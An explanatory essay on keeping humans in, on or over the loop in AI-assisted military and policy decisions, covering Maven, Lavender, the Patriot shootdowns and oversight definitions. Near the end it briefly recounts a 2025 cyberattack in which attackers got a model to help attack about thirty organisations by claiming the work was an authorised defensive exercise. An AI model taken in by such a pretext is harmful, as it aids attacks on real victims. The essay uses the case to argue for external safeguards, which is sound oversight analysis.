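# Keeping Humans Over the Loop in AI-Assisted Policy and Military Decisions

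## How AI enters policy and military decisions

Governments and armed forces use artificial intelligence to help decide which reports an analyst reads first, which building an aircraft strikes, and which options reach a minister. The software rarely has the formal power to decide, but it does much of the work that leads up to a decision and sometimes carries out the steps that follow. People therefore disagree about what role humans should have. A person can approve every decision (a human in the loop), monitor decisions with the power to veto them (on the loop), or set the aims and limits and supervise the results as a whole (over the loop). The appropriate role depends on the kind of decision and on what the software does in it.

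### A decision is a process

Most of the work in a policy or military decision happens before and after a general signs an order or a cabinet votes. People collect and interpret information, and staff turn the interpretation into a handful of options. Someone with authority chooses one, others act on it, and the organisation may learn from the result. An article in E-International Relations (2022) bases its whole argument about military AI on the idea that decisions are outputs of a process, so changing the process changes the decisions.

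The same article gives the example of a "decision point", which in US Army doctrine is a place and time at which the commander or staff expect to make a key decision about a particular course of action. Staff list the possible courses of action beforehand in what is essentially a spreadsheet, next to the events that should trigger each one. During the operation, the commander mostly picks from that list and relies on others to notice when a triggering event has occurred. The people who write the list and track the events therefore settle much of the decision before the commander makes a choice.

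The best-known military model of decision-making comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown fighters in Korea. Boyd described a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, usually called the OODA loop. A pilot takes in what is happening, makes sense of it, picks a manoeuvre, carries it out, and then observes again. If the pilot completes the cycle faster than an opponent, the opponent ends up reacting to a situation that has already changed.

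Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, stresses that Boyd put orientation at the centre of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Orientation is the stage at which experience, culture and analysis turn raw observation into a picture of what is going on. Speed, for which Boyd is often cited, is only part of his argument. According to Raska, AI already has a part in all four stages. It fuses sensor data and recognises patterns early in the cycle, runs simulations for the person who decides, and partly automates the fastest actions, such as missile defence. Raska worries that a commander who leaves orientation to an opaque model may make sense of events faster but still have the wrong picture, in which case the speed is no advantage.

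### Tactical, operational and strategic decisions

Armed forces sort decisions into three levels. Tactical decisions concern a single engagement, such as whether a battery fires at a particular launcher. Operational decisions cover how forces, supplies and strikes are arranged across a campaign. Strategic decisions concern national aims and the use of power. They are rare and hard to reverse, and their goals are open to dispute.

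The American process for planning air strikes shows how the levels connect. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a 72-hour cycle from a commander's guidance to the first sortie. Planners spend the first 12 hours turning guidance into objectives. Over the next 24 hours, they develop, nominate and prioritise targets. They then match targets to weapons, weapons to aircraft, and aircraft to crews and tankers, and write the orders. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see high value for AI in most of the planning stages after the first. They set the first stage aside because it is mainly strategic planning, a different kind of problem.

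Better data can prevent some military mistakes but not others. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because it misidentified the building, an error that better data can prevent. Napoleon's mistake was deciding to invade Russia at all, and better maps would not have settled whether he should.

Two invented cases illustrate the contrast. In the first, a headquarters is running an air campaign, and its software proposes 1,000 targets a day, each of which officers must judge. A single desk working round the clock would have about 86 seconds per target, and ten desks would have a little over 14 minutes. The officers ask the same questions each time, such as whether the target is a missile launcher, whether it is still there, and who lives next door. Results come back within days, so a headquarters that checks them can count its errors and correct its methods.

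In the second case, a cabinet must decide once whether to impose a naval blockade on a rival state that is shipping missiles to an armed group. Some ministers want to stop the missiles, some want to force the rival to negotiate, and others mainly want to reassure an ally. The rival may treat the blockade as an act of war. The cabinet doesn't have a large set of similar blockades to test the advice against, and it can't go back and choose differently if the decision turns out badly.

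The levels can overlap. An essay in War on the Rocks, a US journal of defence analysis, cites British targeting doctrine, under which a legal adviser assesses whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser assesses whether it would be wise. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a lawful strike on an enemy commander who is secretly in contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire. Killing him would almost certainly end the talks. One of the headquarters' thousand targets could be like this commander, which would make the strike a strategic decision even though it looked like all the others.

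### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions, but leaves the formal decision to a person. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. The distinction depends on what triggers the use of force, not on how sophisticated the software is or how much it influences people.

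Autonomous engagement is older than the current wave of AI. In the 1980s the United States deployed the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators switch on that mode. They operate within narrow limits and use parameters that people set in advance. Ukraine's newer Saker Scout drone recognises objects by machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) cites reports that Ukrainian forces have used it in a fully autonomous mode. By contrast, Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems process surveillance data to propose targets and possible combatants to officers, but do not fire weapons themselves.

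Decision support can still come very close to firing a weapon. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define a decision support system by six functions. It takes in data, generates insights for each user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares its knowledge with other users, and connects directly to other military software. As an example of the fourth function, the American system they studied automatically sends the target data and the order to fire to an artillery unit once a person approves a target. The system counts as decision support because a person must give that approval.

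### Inside the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the most widely reported military decision-support system. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who were searching drone footage frame by frame. Google was the project's first main contractor but let the contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees protested in 2018 (Newsmax, *AI at War*, 2026). Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over and built the present platform. It has two main parts: computer-vision algorithms that detect objects in images and video, and a single display that brings all the feeds together (Shabibi, *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, 2026).

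Maven first combines data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, which draws on Palantir's public demonstrations. Without such a platform, soldiers collect this material by hand from separate systems, if they can get it at all.

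In the next step, nomination, the algorithms scan the imagery and draw yellow boxes around possible targets, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and areas that nobody may strike. *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, a practitioner account, describes how detections from a satellite pass appear on the display for the whole staff in real time. In the sequence that Probasco (2024) observed at a US Army corps for *Building the Tech Coalition*, analysts and officers still have to identify the object in each yellow box, locate it precisely, and filter the candidates down to lawful targets.

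The remaining targets must then be ranked and matched with weapons. One component, the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender", proposes an aircraft or gun and a munition for each target. The software sends a request for approval up the chain of command and, once it is approved, sends the assignment to the firing unit. Analysts later assess the damage and record their findings in the same system, where they inform the next round of targeting.

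Probasco reports that the corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. This famous figure needs some care because it comes from research that relied heavily on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on the system. It also compares only efficiency, not how often either cell chose the right target. Army leaders wanted to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed, compared with 1,000 a day at the invented headquarters.

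### What a language model does for a policy staff

The cabinet dealing with the blockade needs help with documents more than it needs yellow boxes, so the relevant tool is the language model, an AI system trained to produce text. An official gives it documents and a question, and it writes a response.

Suppose the ministers' staff have 300 cables and intelligence reports about the rival's shipping. A language model can summarise them in two pages. It can estimate the probability that the rival will send warships to escort its convoys within a month. It can also draft options, such as a full blockade, inspections of suspicious ships, or sanctions on the shipping companies, with the costs and benefits of each. These tasks require a lot of judgement, even though they look clerical. The summary omits most of what the cables contain, and the forecast gives a probability for one question but not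 for related ones. The ministers then end up debating the options in the draft.

Military staffs do similar work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list the automatic drafting of situation updates, mission reports and orders as a function of decision support. They add that a system could highlight unusual behaviour by an adversary for a senior regional commander, assess the risk, and suggest ways to deter it. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) gives a more routine example from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial language models. The two kinds of tool also overlap, since Maven's users can query it in ordinary English through a language model. As of April 2026 that model was Anthropic's Claude, although the Pentagon and Anthropic were already ending their work together over the limits that the company wanted on its use.

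### Who uses these tools

Maven had about 20,000 active users in 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The growth accompanied the war with Iran, and officials partly credit Maven for the rapid pace of strikes in that war. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) also reports that Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application, and that officials say the military uses Maven to process about 6 million pages of text a day. By November the Coast Guard was seeking Maven too, according to *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

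Maven is no longer used only for targeting. The Pentagon's chief AI officer told reporters that it also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

Language models have spread further. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon gave those workers access to versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Later that month, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported an official's count of the portal's users. Both figures come from officials and count people regardless of how they use the models, so a clerk who tidies an email counts the same as a planner who drafts a war plan.

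Other countries have their own systems. Ukraine uses Delta, Israel uses Gospel and Lavender, and China is experimenting with decision support at both the tactical and strategic levels. NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025.

### Influence before the moment of choice

In 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, leader of the Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, recounts that Maven's algorithms detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, who lost an arm, says they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. A person decided to attack, but the question would probably not have come up if the algorithms had not detected the vehicle.

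*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, describes the general pattern. As systems do more of the filtering and ranking, the person keeps the authority to decide, but the information on the screen partly determines the decision. The essay in War on the Rocks uses "triage trap" for a workflow that determines which options a commander sees. At the headquarters, an officer can reject a bad target on the list, but nothing prompts the officer to think about the school that no algorithm marked on the map. In the cabinet room, ministers may spend three hours debating a blockade against sanctions because the draft contained those two options and left out a private approach to the rival's president.

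Human aides have always filtered what their superiors see, and a minister's private office can withhold an option as thoroughly as any algorithm. But software can do this on a different scale. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. When many staffs share one platform, an object it fails to detect can be missing from all their screens at once, whereas a minister who suspects that a human aide is overlooking something can ask a different aide.

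## Human in the loop and human on the loop

The word "loop" comes from control engineering. A sensor measures something, a controller works out what to change, an actuator changes it, and the sensor measures again. A thermostat and a boiler can repeat this cycle for years without human help. The engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues, who studied machines that people operate from a distance, distinguished two ways to involve a person. In direct teleoperation, the operator steers every movement. In supervisory control, the machine runs its own loop while a person monitors it and can take over or reprogram it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), who criticize the whole vocabulary in *Humanwashing*, think that a drawing of this arrangement by Sheridan's group may be one of the earliest to show such a loop.

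### From cockpits to weapons

Aviation researchers borrowed the word "loop" as cockpits became more automated. They described a pilot as "out of the loop" when the pilot had lost track of what the aircraft was doing, even while sitting at the controls. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does unaided, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails.

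*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) identifies three traditions behind "human in the loop", each of which gives the person a different job. In aviation the person prevents unintended harm, in the debate about autonomous weapons they authorise the use of force, and in machine learning their corrections help to train the model. A contractor who labels drone images could therefore be "in the loop" in the machine-learning sense even if they never hear about a strike.

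Campaigners popularised the terms. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch classed weapons as human-in-the-loop if they attack only on a human command, human-on-the-loop if they attack by themselves but a person can override them, and human-out-of-the-loop if they need no human input. Armed forces and officials adopted the terms but didn't agree on one meaning. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a training card for British defence project teams, requires human input at every stage before a person counts as in the loop. Maven would fail that test because nobody approves each yellow box before it appears, though it would pass a looser test based only on the final strike.

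### What happens if the person does nothing

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture with a causal one. They compare a human in the loop to a gate, since no decision takes effect until that person has approved it. More formally, a person is in the loop of a process if and only if the process can't effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution.

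With a human on the loop, the system decides and acts by default while a person watches and can stop or change each action. Baum and Laux define "default" as the course the process takes when nobody outside it intervenes. A person is on the loop if every default course ends in a decision that the person could prevent, modify or override.

The line between a human in the loop and a human on the loop falls in the middle of a well-known scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. The difference matters if an operator's headset fails, because a system at level six would launch the missile without hearing from the operator, and one at level five would not.

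Which of these is safer depends on what happens if the human does nothing. At the invented headquarters with its 1,000 proposed targets a day, a missing approval usually means that a launcher survives until the next day. On a ship under missile attack, it may mean that the ship sinks, which is why air defence systems have an automatic mode.

A supervisor who watches and deliberately does nothing is a harder case. If the system needs her sign-off, she is in the loop, even if signing is routine. If it doesn't, she is on the loop, and her silence makes no causal difference to the action she allows. Baum and Laux argue that she is still doing something, because she would have stopped a defective action. But a log of 40 correct interceptions looks the same whether she was alert or asleep. Her commander could test her alertness by feeding false tracks into an exercise and counting how many she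 stops.

An officer who approves everything is in the loop by definition, since nothing happens without his click. Baum and Laux agree, but they don't consider him an overseer, a title they reserve for someone whom the organisation has prepared to monitor and intervene, and who is able to do so. They add that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory one in it. In both cases, the person's position in or on the loop doesn't by itself show whether they would have stopped a bad decision.

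Whether a human is in the loop also depends on the decision. The British card uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and releases the missile, which then switches on its own radar, finds the target and calculates the interception. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the final approach. With Maven, an officer may be in the loop for every strike but can review only what reaches them, and no person approves the software's failure to mark a school.

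Most writers use "on the loop" to describe a person who watches the system live. Baum and Laux use the term more broadly, to also include a person who reviews the logs each week and a person who sets the boundaries before the system runs. Neither of these two can stop an individual action as it happens, and other writers call their position "over the loop".

### Four things the person needs

Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told lawmakers at a congressional hearing in September 2026 that an approval button alone doesn't demonstrate control, Military Times reported. Witnesses said the person making the final decision often lacks information, time, or the ability or authority to challenge the recommendation. That person also needs competence. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* makes it a condition that analysts know when to question the machine.

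An approver needs to know why the system recommends an action and to have some source of information besides the system. A useful test, from Baum and Laux, is whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement by independent means. A judge who reads a risk score alongside the case file could have, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay could not. An officer who views a satellite image, a drone feed and an intercept through one platform that has already highlighted certain details is somewhere between the judge and the surgeon.

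Someone on the loop has to know what the system is about to do, early enough to intervene. They also have to stay attentive through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong, so Bainbridge's irony applies fully. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) therefore recommends putting a human in the loop to approve discrete actions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and on the loop to supervise actions that come too fast for anyone to approve.

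According to Mitchell and colleagues, who write about AI agents in general, the approver must judge each step as an expert would, foresee side effects and keep track of a plan with many steps. But after enough prompts, people stop paying close attention. This is known in the literature as "approval fatigue", and it adds to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

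Officers must have the authority to refuse in practice as well as on paper. If an officer must write a page of justification for every refusal and nothing for an approval, the workflow largely determines his decisions. The same is true in a unit whose superiors count targets per day.

How much time a person needs depends on the other three. The September hearing opened with a case from Kirkuk, Iraq. In 2004 Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had only moments, but he had a clear view of the man's face, the experience to read it, and command of the squad. An officer who sees the same car as a box on a screen might need much longer to reach the same conclusion, or might never reach it.

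### Lavender and approval in form only

The best-known allegation that human approval became a formality concerns Israel's use of the AI system Lavender in Gaza. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) cited unnamed sources and reported that the Israeli army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. Fortune (2024) relayed the account without verifying it, and described scores from 1 to 100 and a list of up to 37,000 people.

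Somebody must choose a threshold to turn such scores into a target list. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, two critics of the system, explain this step in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site Netzpolitik. Everyone who scores above the threshold goes on the list, so lowering it adds people about whom the evidence is weaker. Whoever sets the threshold affects thousands of cases at once, before any officer sees the first name to approve.

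If the sources are right, officers approved targets quickly. In the passage that Longreads (2024) excerpted, Abraham writes that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to check why the machine had chosen a person or examine the raw intelligence. One source said that officers were often a "rubber stamp" and would spend about 20 seconds on a target, enough to make sure that it was male.

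A check of that kind catches a woman whom the system has marked by mistake, but not a man who has the same name as a militant. Checking all 37,000 people would take about 206 working hours at 20 seconds each, and more than 6,000 at ten minutes each. This may help explain why a headquarters under pressure might settle for the shorter check.

The Israeli army rejects the account. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF said that Lavender "is not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the army uses no AI that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes three human steps. A trained analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after an individual assessment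 of the expected civilian harm. The IDF also says that a person's presence in the database can't be the only basis for an attack.

These accounts contradict each other about what the software does, but they conflict less than they seem to about the human role. The army describes what its procedures require, while Abraham's sources describe what officers did in the first weeks of a war, so both could be accurate if officers cut corners. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two versions and asks whether anyone vets a target after the machine's initial assessment. The IDF says its rules require this, but its account gives no figure for how long analysts spend on a name or how many they reject. A rejection rate would tell outsiders more than another description of the procedure. The 20-second figure is a serious allegation from people who say they were there, and nobody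 outside the army can currently check it.

No one disputes that a person approved the strikes. If Abraham's sources are right, the officers using Lavender were in the loop by every definition except the strict British one, but their involvement made almost no difference to what happened to the men on the list.

### A thousand strikes in a day

The war with Iran raised the question of time on a larger scale. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, according to military fact sheets and statements collected in Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, called the effort nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" assault on Iraq in 2003. According to DefenseScoop, Cooper also said that humans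 would always make the final decision to shoot, while AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days.

War on the Rocks divides the length of a day by the number of strikes and gets about 86 seconds per strike, the same as in the hypothetical headquarters. This figure assumes that a single reviewer checks the targets one at a time, around the clock, and no armed force has to work that way.

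The time a review should take is a more informative starting point. If ten minutes is enough, a thousand reviews take about 167 person-hours, which 14 reviewers can supply if each works one 12-hour shift. The pace also fell, to 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to an estimate Newsmax cites from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

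| Targets per day | Time each for one reviewer working round the clock | Person-hours at ten minutes each | Reviewers on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 167 | 14 |
| 500 | 173 seconds | 83 | 7 |
| 300 | 288 seconds | 50 | 5 |

Fourteen reviewers is a small number for a superpower at war. If officers had only 86 seconds per target, staffing decisions would have been as much the cause as the speed of the software. A fuller review, with an analyst, a lawyer and a policy adviser each spending ten minutes on each target, would need 42 people, which a superpower could still supply.

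Senior authority is harder to multiply. Suppose one target in ten raises a question that only the commanding general may settle, such as a likely high number of civilian deaths. At ten minutes each, the resulting 100 cases a day would take 16 hours and 40 minutes, leaving the general no time for other duties. He can spend less time on each case, delegate the authority to colonels, or let fewer cases reach him. Each option raises the number of strikes and changes who makes the hardest judgements or how carefully they are made.

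If a mobile launcher will drive off in four minutes, a ten-minute review is useless however many reviewers are available. Speed is the real constraint with such targets, so they are the strongest case for quick approval. There is much less reason to hurry when the target is a fixed building.

The calculation also assumes that the review happened on the day of the strike, but much of it probably happened earlier. The Washington Times (2026) reported that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the opening attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning and refining that set of targets. Officers may therefore have studied many of the 1,000 targets without time pressure. The 86-second figure isn't evidence that reviewers were careless, though it does show how little one person could have rechecked on the day.

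A review can also go out of date. On that first day a Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. The building had once stood inside an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound, but a dividing wall went up between 2013 and 2016, and by 2026 the school had its own website. US investigators said that American forces probably carried out the strike, but by September the Pentagon hadn't released their findings, and it isn't clear from public evidence whether Maven was involved. Whatever the cause, somebody needed to check shortly before launch that the building was still a military one.

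In November, O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, put the first month's total at 13,000 targets, or a little over 430 a day. Former officials told him that the systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One of these officials, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, said that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Adding more reviewers would not have corrected that mistake, because each reviewer considered only one target at a time.

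### The Patriot shootdowns and the limits of a veto

The 2003 invasion of Iraq tested the live veto in combat. American Patriot batteries, which have an automatic mode, shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

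In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. Patriot had classified the aircraft, from its flight path and speed, as a radar-homing missile. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't answer. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They lacked the wider air picture that other units had, because part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and taught them little about false alarms. It had also taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

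The crew had authority but little of what the other three demands call for. They could have held fire, but with poor information, one minute to decide and the wrong training, they had no good reason to.

The case isn't purely a test of the veto, because the British summary describes the crew as launching the missile, which means they approved the shot. But a US Defense Science Board task force that examined Patriot's record in the war called the operating protocol largely automatic in its 2005 report. In practice, approving a launch was almost the same as choosing not to veto one, because once the system had identified a threat, under a doctrine of firing early, the crew needed a reason not to fire.

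Two shootdowns also can't show how often a veto works, because nobody has a count of the wrong engagements that crews stopped. A friendly aircraft that lands safely doesn't lead to an inquiry. The task force noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties past dozens of batteries, so even a very rare fault would eventually kill someone. It recommended more operator involvement and control.

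Some invented numbers show why a veto can be weaker than it sounds. Suppose that a system is about to fire at the wrong aircraft. The officer on watch has a 0.7 chance of noticing that something is off. If she notices, she has a 0.8 chance of judging the situation rightly, and if she judges it rightly, she has a 0.5 chance of acting in time. She must succeed at all three, so her chance of preventing the mistake is

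0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.28.

Each figure is tolerable on its own, but together they mean that 72 of every 100 wrong engagements go ahead. Improving the lowest figure helps most. A better display that raises the chance of noticing from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise the overall chance of stopping a wrong engagement from 0.28 to only 0.36, while enough extra time to raise the last figure from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise it to about 0.50. Adding a second officer with the same chances would raise it to 0.48 if the two failed independently. The gain will be smaller if they watch the same screen and have the same training, because they will tend to miss the same things.

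Requiring approval also has an advantage, because the system cannot engage until someone approves. The approver therefore doesn't have to intervene in time to prevent a mistake. On the same figures, the chance of stopping the engagement is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. This advantage lasts only as long as the approver looks as carefully as the watcher does. By Abraham's account, the officers using Lavender had close to no chance of noticing a mistake.

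In 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, argued that supervision on the loop collapses under realistic conditions, because automation bias and short decision windows turn it into rubber-stamping. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defensive systems, which would probably cover Patriot. A five-second minimum would help with the last of the three chances but do little for the other two. The reported 20 seconds per name in Gaza was four times as long, and according to the source it still amounted to a rubber stamp.

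ARI's point about newer software is stronger. Patriot and Aegis follow explicit if-then rules, so engineers can trace afterwards why a system fired. A machine-learning model has no such list of rules, and in conditions unlike its training data it can give a wrong answer with high confidence and no warning sign. A crew that receives no warning is less likely to notice the error, which it must do before it can veto the action.

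### Whether there is a loop at all

Wilson and colleagues object to the word "loop". In Sheridan's systems, information travels from the sensors to the controller, and instructions travel back to the machinery that the sensors observe, which completes a loop. In most decision systems, information arrives from many places and a decision comes out, but nobody routinely sends the result back to each source. A person who approves the decision is therefore one step in a one-way process.

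They also think that the word "loop" makes it easy to confuse being informed with having control. A colleague who asks to be "kept in the loop" wants to receive the emails and doesn't expect to act on them, whereas an engineer's control loop exists to change something. A government that promises a human in the loop can get credit for human control when the human is only kept informed. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", after greenwashing, and they advise readers to ask what effect the human has and whether there is any evidence for it.

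The objection is right about many office systems but weaker for military ones. A Patriot battery is a control loop in the engineering sense, since its radar tracks an object, its computer classifies the object, the battery fires a missile, and the radar scans again. Aircraft and spacecraft also work as control loops, and Hobbs and Li define "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" for them without difficulty.

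In a bombing campaign, feedback comes more slowly, through analysts' damage reports. A War on the Rocks essay describes a longer feedback loop, in which inquiries reconstruct what people saw and assumed so that the organisation can change its procedures. The 2021 review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul was one such inquiry. The essay warns that a system would break this loop if nobody could trace how it nominated targets.

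People can also break the loop by not collecting the results. At the September hearing, Feldstein asked to what extent the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. The Pentagon's inspector general had reported in May that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Without that work, a targeting campaign starts to resemble the one-way line Wilson and colleagues describe.

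There is also a practical case for keeping the term, which already appears in policies, contracts and parliamentary questions. A new word would soon attract the same misuse. Baum and Laux keep the familiar labels and add a test that doesn't depend on the picture of a loop. An official told that a system has a human in the loop can ask which decision the claim refers to, and what would happen if the human did nothing.

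The word "loop" fits the cabinet and its blockade least well. The ministers are in the loop by the causal test, because no ship sails until they agree. But they will decide only once, so whatever they learn from the rival's reaction will come too late to change the decision, and they may never face a similar enough case to use the lesson.

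## Human over the loop

The phrase "human over the loop" has two meanings. Some writers use it as another name for "on the loop", where a person watches a system at work and can take control. Others use it for people who supervise the system as a whole, setting its aims and limits and checking its results over days or months without approving or watching each decision.

### Two meanings of the phrase

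Singapore's data-protection regulator, the PDPC, uses the first meaning. Its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a voluntary guide for organisations, has a single category called "human-over-the-loop (or human-on-the-loop)". In this category, a person monitors the system and can take over when something unexpected happens, such as a model failure. The guide's example is a driver using GPS navigation, which offers several routes. The driver picks one and can change the settings during the trip if there is congestion ahead.

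The example doesn't fit the category very well. A navigator never turns the wheel, so if the driver does nothing, the car misses the turn. By the causal test Baum and Laux use, this driver is in the loop. The driver would be on the loop only in a car that steered itself along the route.

Another case in the same guide is closer to the second meaning. Suade Labs, whose software helps banks with regulatory reports, has human experts interpret the software's results and classes this as human-in-the-loop. It uses "human-over-the-loop" for tuning the model. Some customers prefer false alarms to missed cases and others prefer the reverse, so people adjust the model to suit them. Each adjustment affects every later result, much like the choice of a threshold for Lavender's scores.

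*'Human-in-the-Loop' Is Not a Magic Wand* (Shepherdson, 2026) uses the second meaning. Shepherdson, who runs a compliance company and teaches AI governance, distinguishes an analyst who watches fraud alerts as they arrive (on the loop) from the leaders who decide whether to expand, restrict, pause or retire the fraud system (over the loop). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) summarizes the role over the loop as "Sets objectives; reviews aggregates".

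The second meaning should have its own term because the two positions give people different powers. Someone on the loop can stop the next action, while someone over the loop usually learns of a bad action after it has happened and can only prevent later ones. A member of parliament who hears that a human is "over" a weapon system needs to know which position the minister means.

The positions also fail in different ways. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, a person on the loop is prone to fading vigilance and alert fatigue, while a person over the loop may be late to detect drift and harm to individuals. Shorter shifts help a tired person on the loop, but they don't help a person over the loop who checks too few cases.

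Without the second meaning, there is no name for the common arrangement in which a system runs automatically and people regularly review it. PDPC gives the example of an online shop that fully automates its food recommendations and regularly reviews whether the risk of harm is still low. PDPC classes the shop as human-out-of-the-loop, as it would a shop that did no reviews. Others use "human in the loop" to cover this arrangement. IAPP's *Human in the Loop in AI Risk Management* observes that the term sometimes refers to supervision of an overall AI system and sometimes to a person who deals with its outputs.

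*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats real-time oversight and oversight of the whole system as separate layers, but one person can do both. It gives the example of a radiologist who overrides a wrong result from a diagnostic system and also reports that such results keep appearing. The override protects one patient, while the report may lead the hospital to change or withdraw the system.

### The parts of supervision over the loop

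Suppose the invented headquarters lets software decide where to send drones for a second look. The software makes 1,000 assignments a day. No officer approves or watches them, but officers still approve every strike. Supervision over the loop then has seven parts.

People first set the aims. The drones could look mainly for missile launchers or mainly for civilians near likely targets, and the software has no basis for choosing between them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on where autonomous systems still need human judgement, counts the ability to set and reset goals as part of controlling a system, and it limits AI to an advisory role when people choose higher-level goals. The aims also have to be specific enough for a checker to recognise a failure. "Improve awareness" is too vague, because almost any flight would satisfy it.

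Operating limits are the conditions outside which the system must stop or pass the case to a person, such as a minimum fuel level or a 20-kilometre strip along a neighbour's border. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that a mechanism outside the AI model should enforce these limits. He cites a cyberattack disclosed in 2025, in which state-linked attackers used a model against roughly thirty organisations by telling it that the work was an authorised defensive exercise. Deceiving the model in this way would not disable a separate mechanism.

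Oktenli also warns that individually harmless steps can add up to serious harm. Checking each flight separately would allow 40 drones to gather just outside the 20-kilometre strip on the same night, and the neighbour might think they were preparing to attack. The headquarters therefore needs limits on totals and patterns as well as on single actions.

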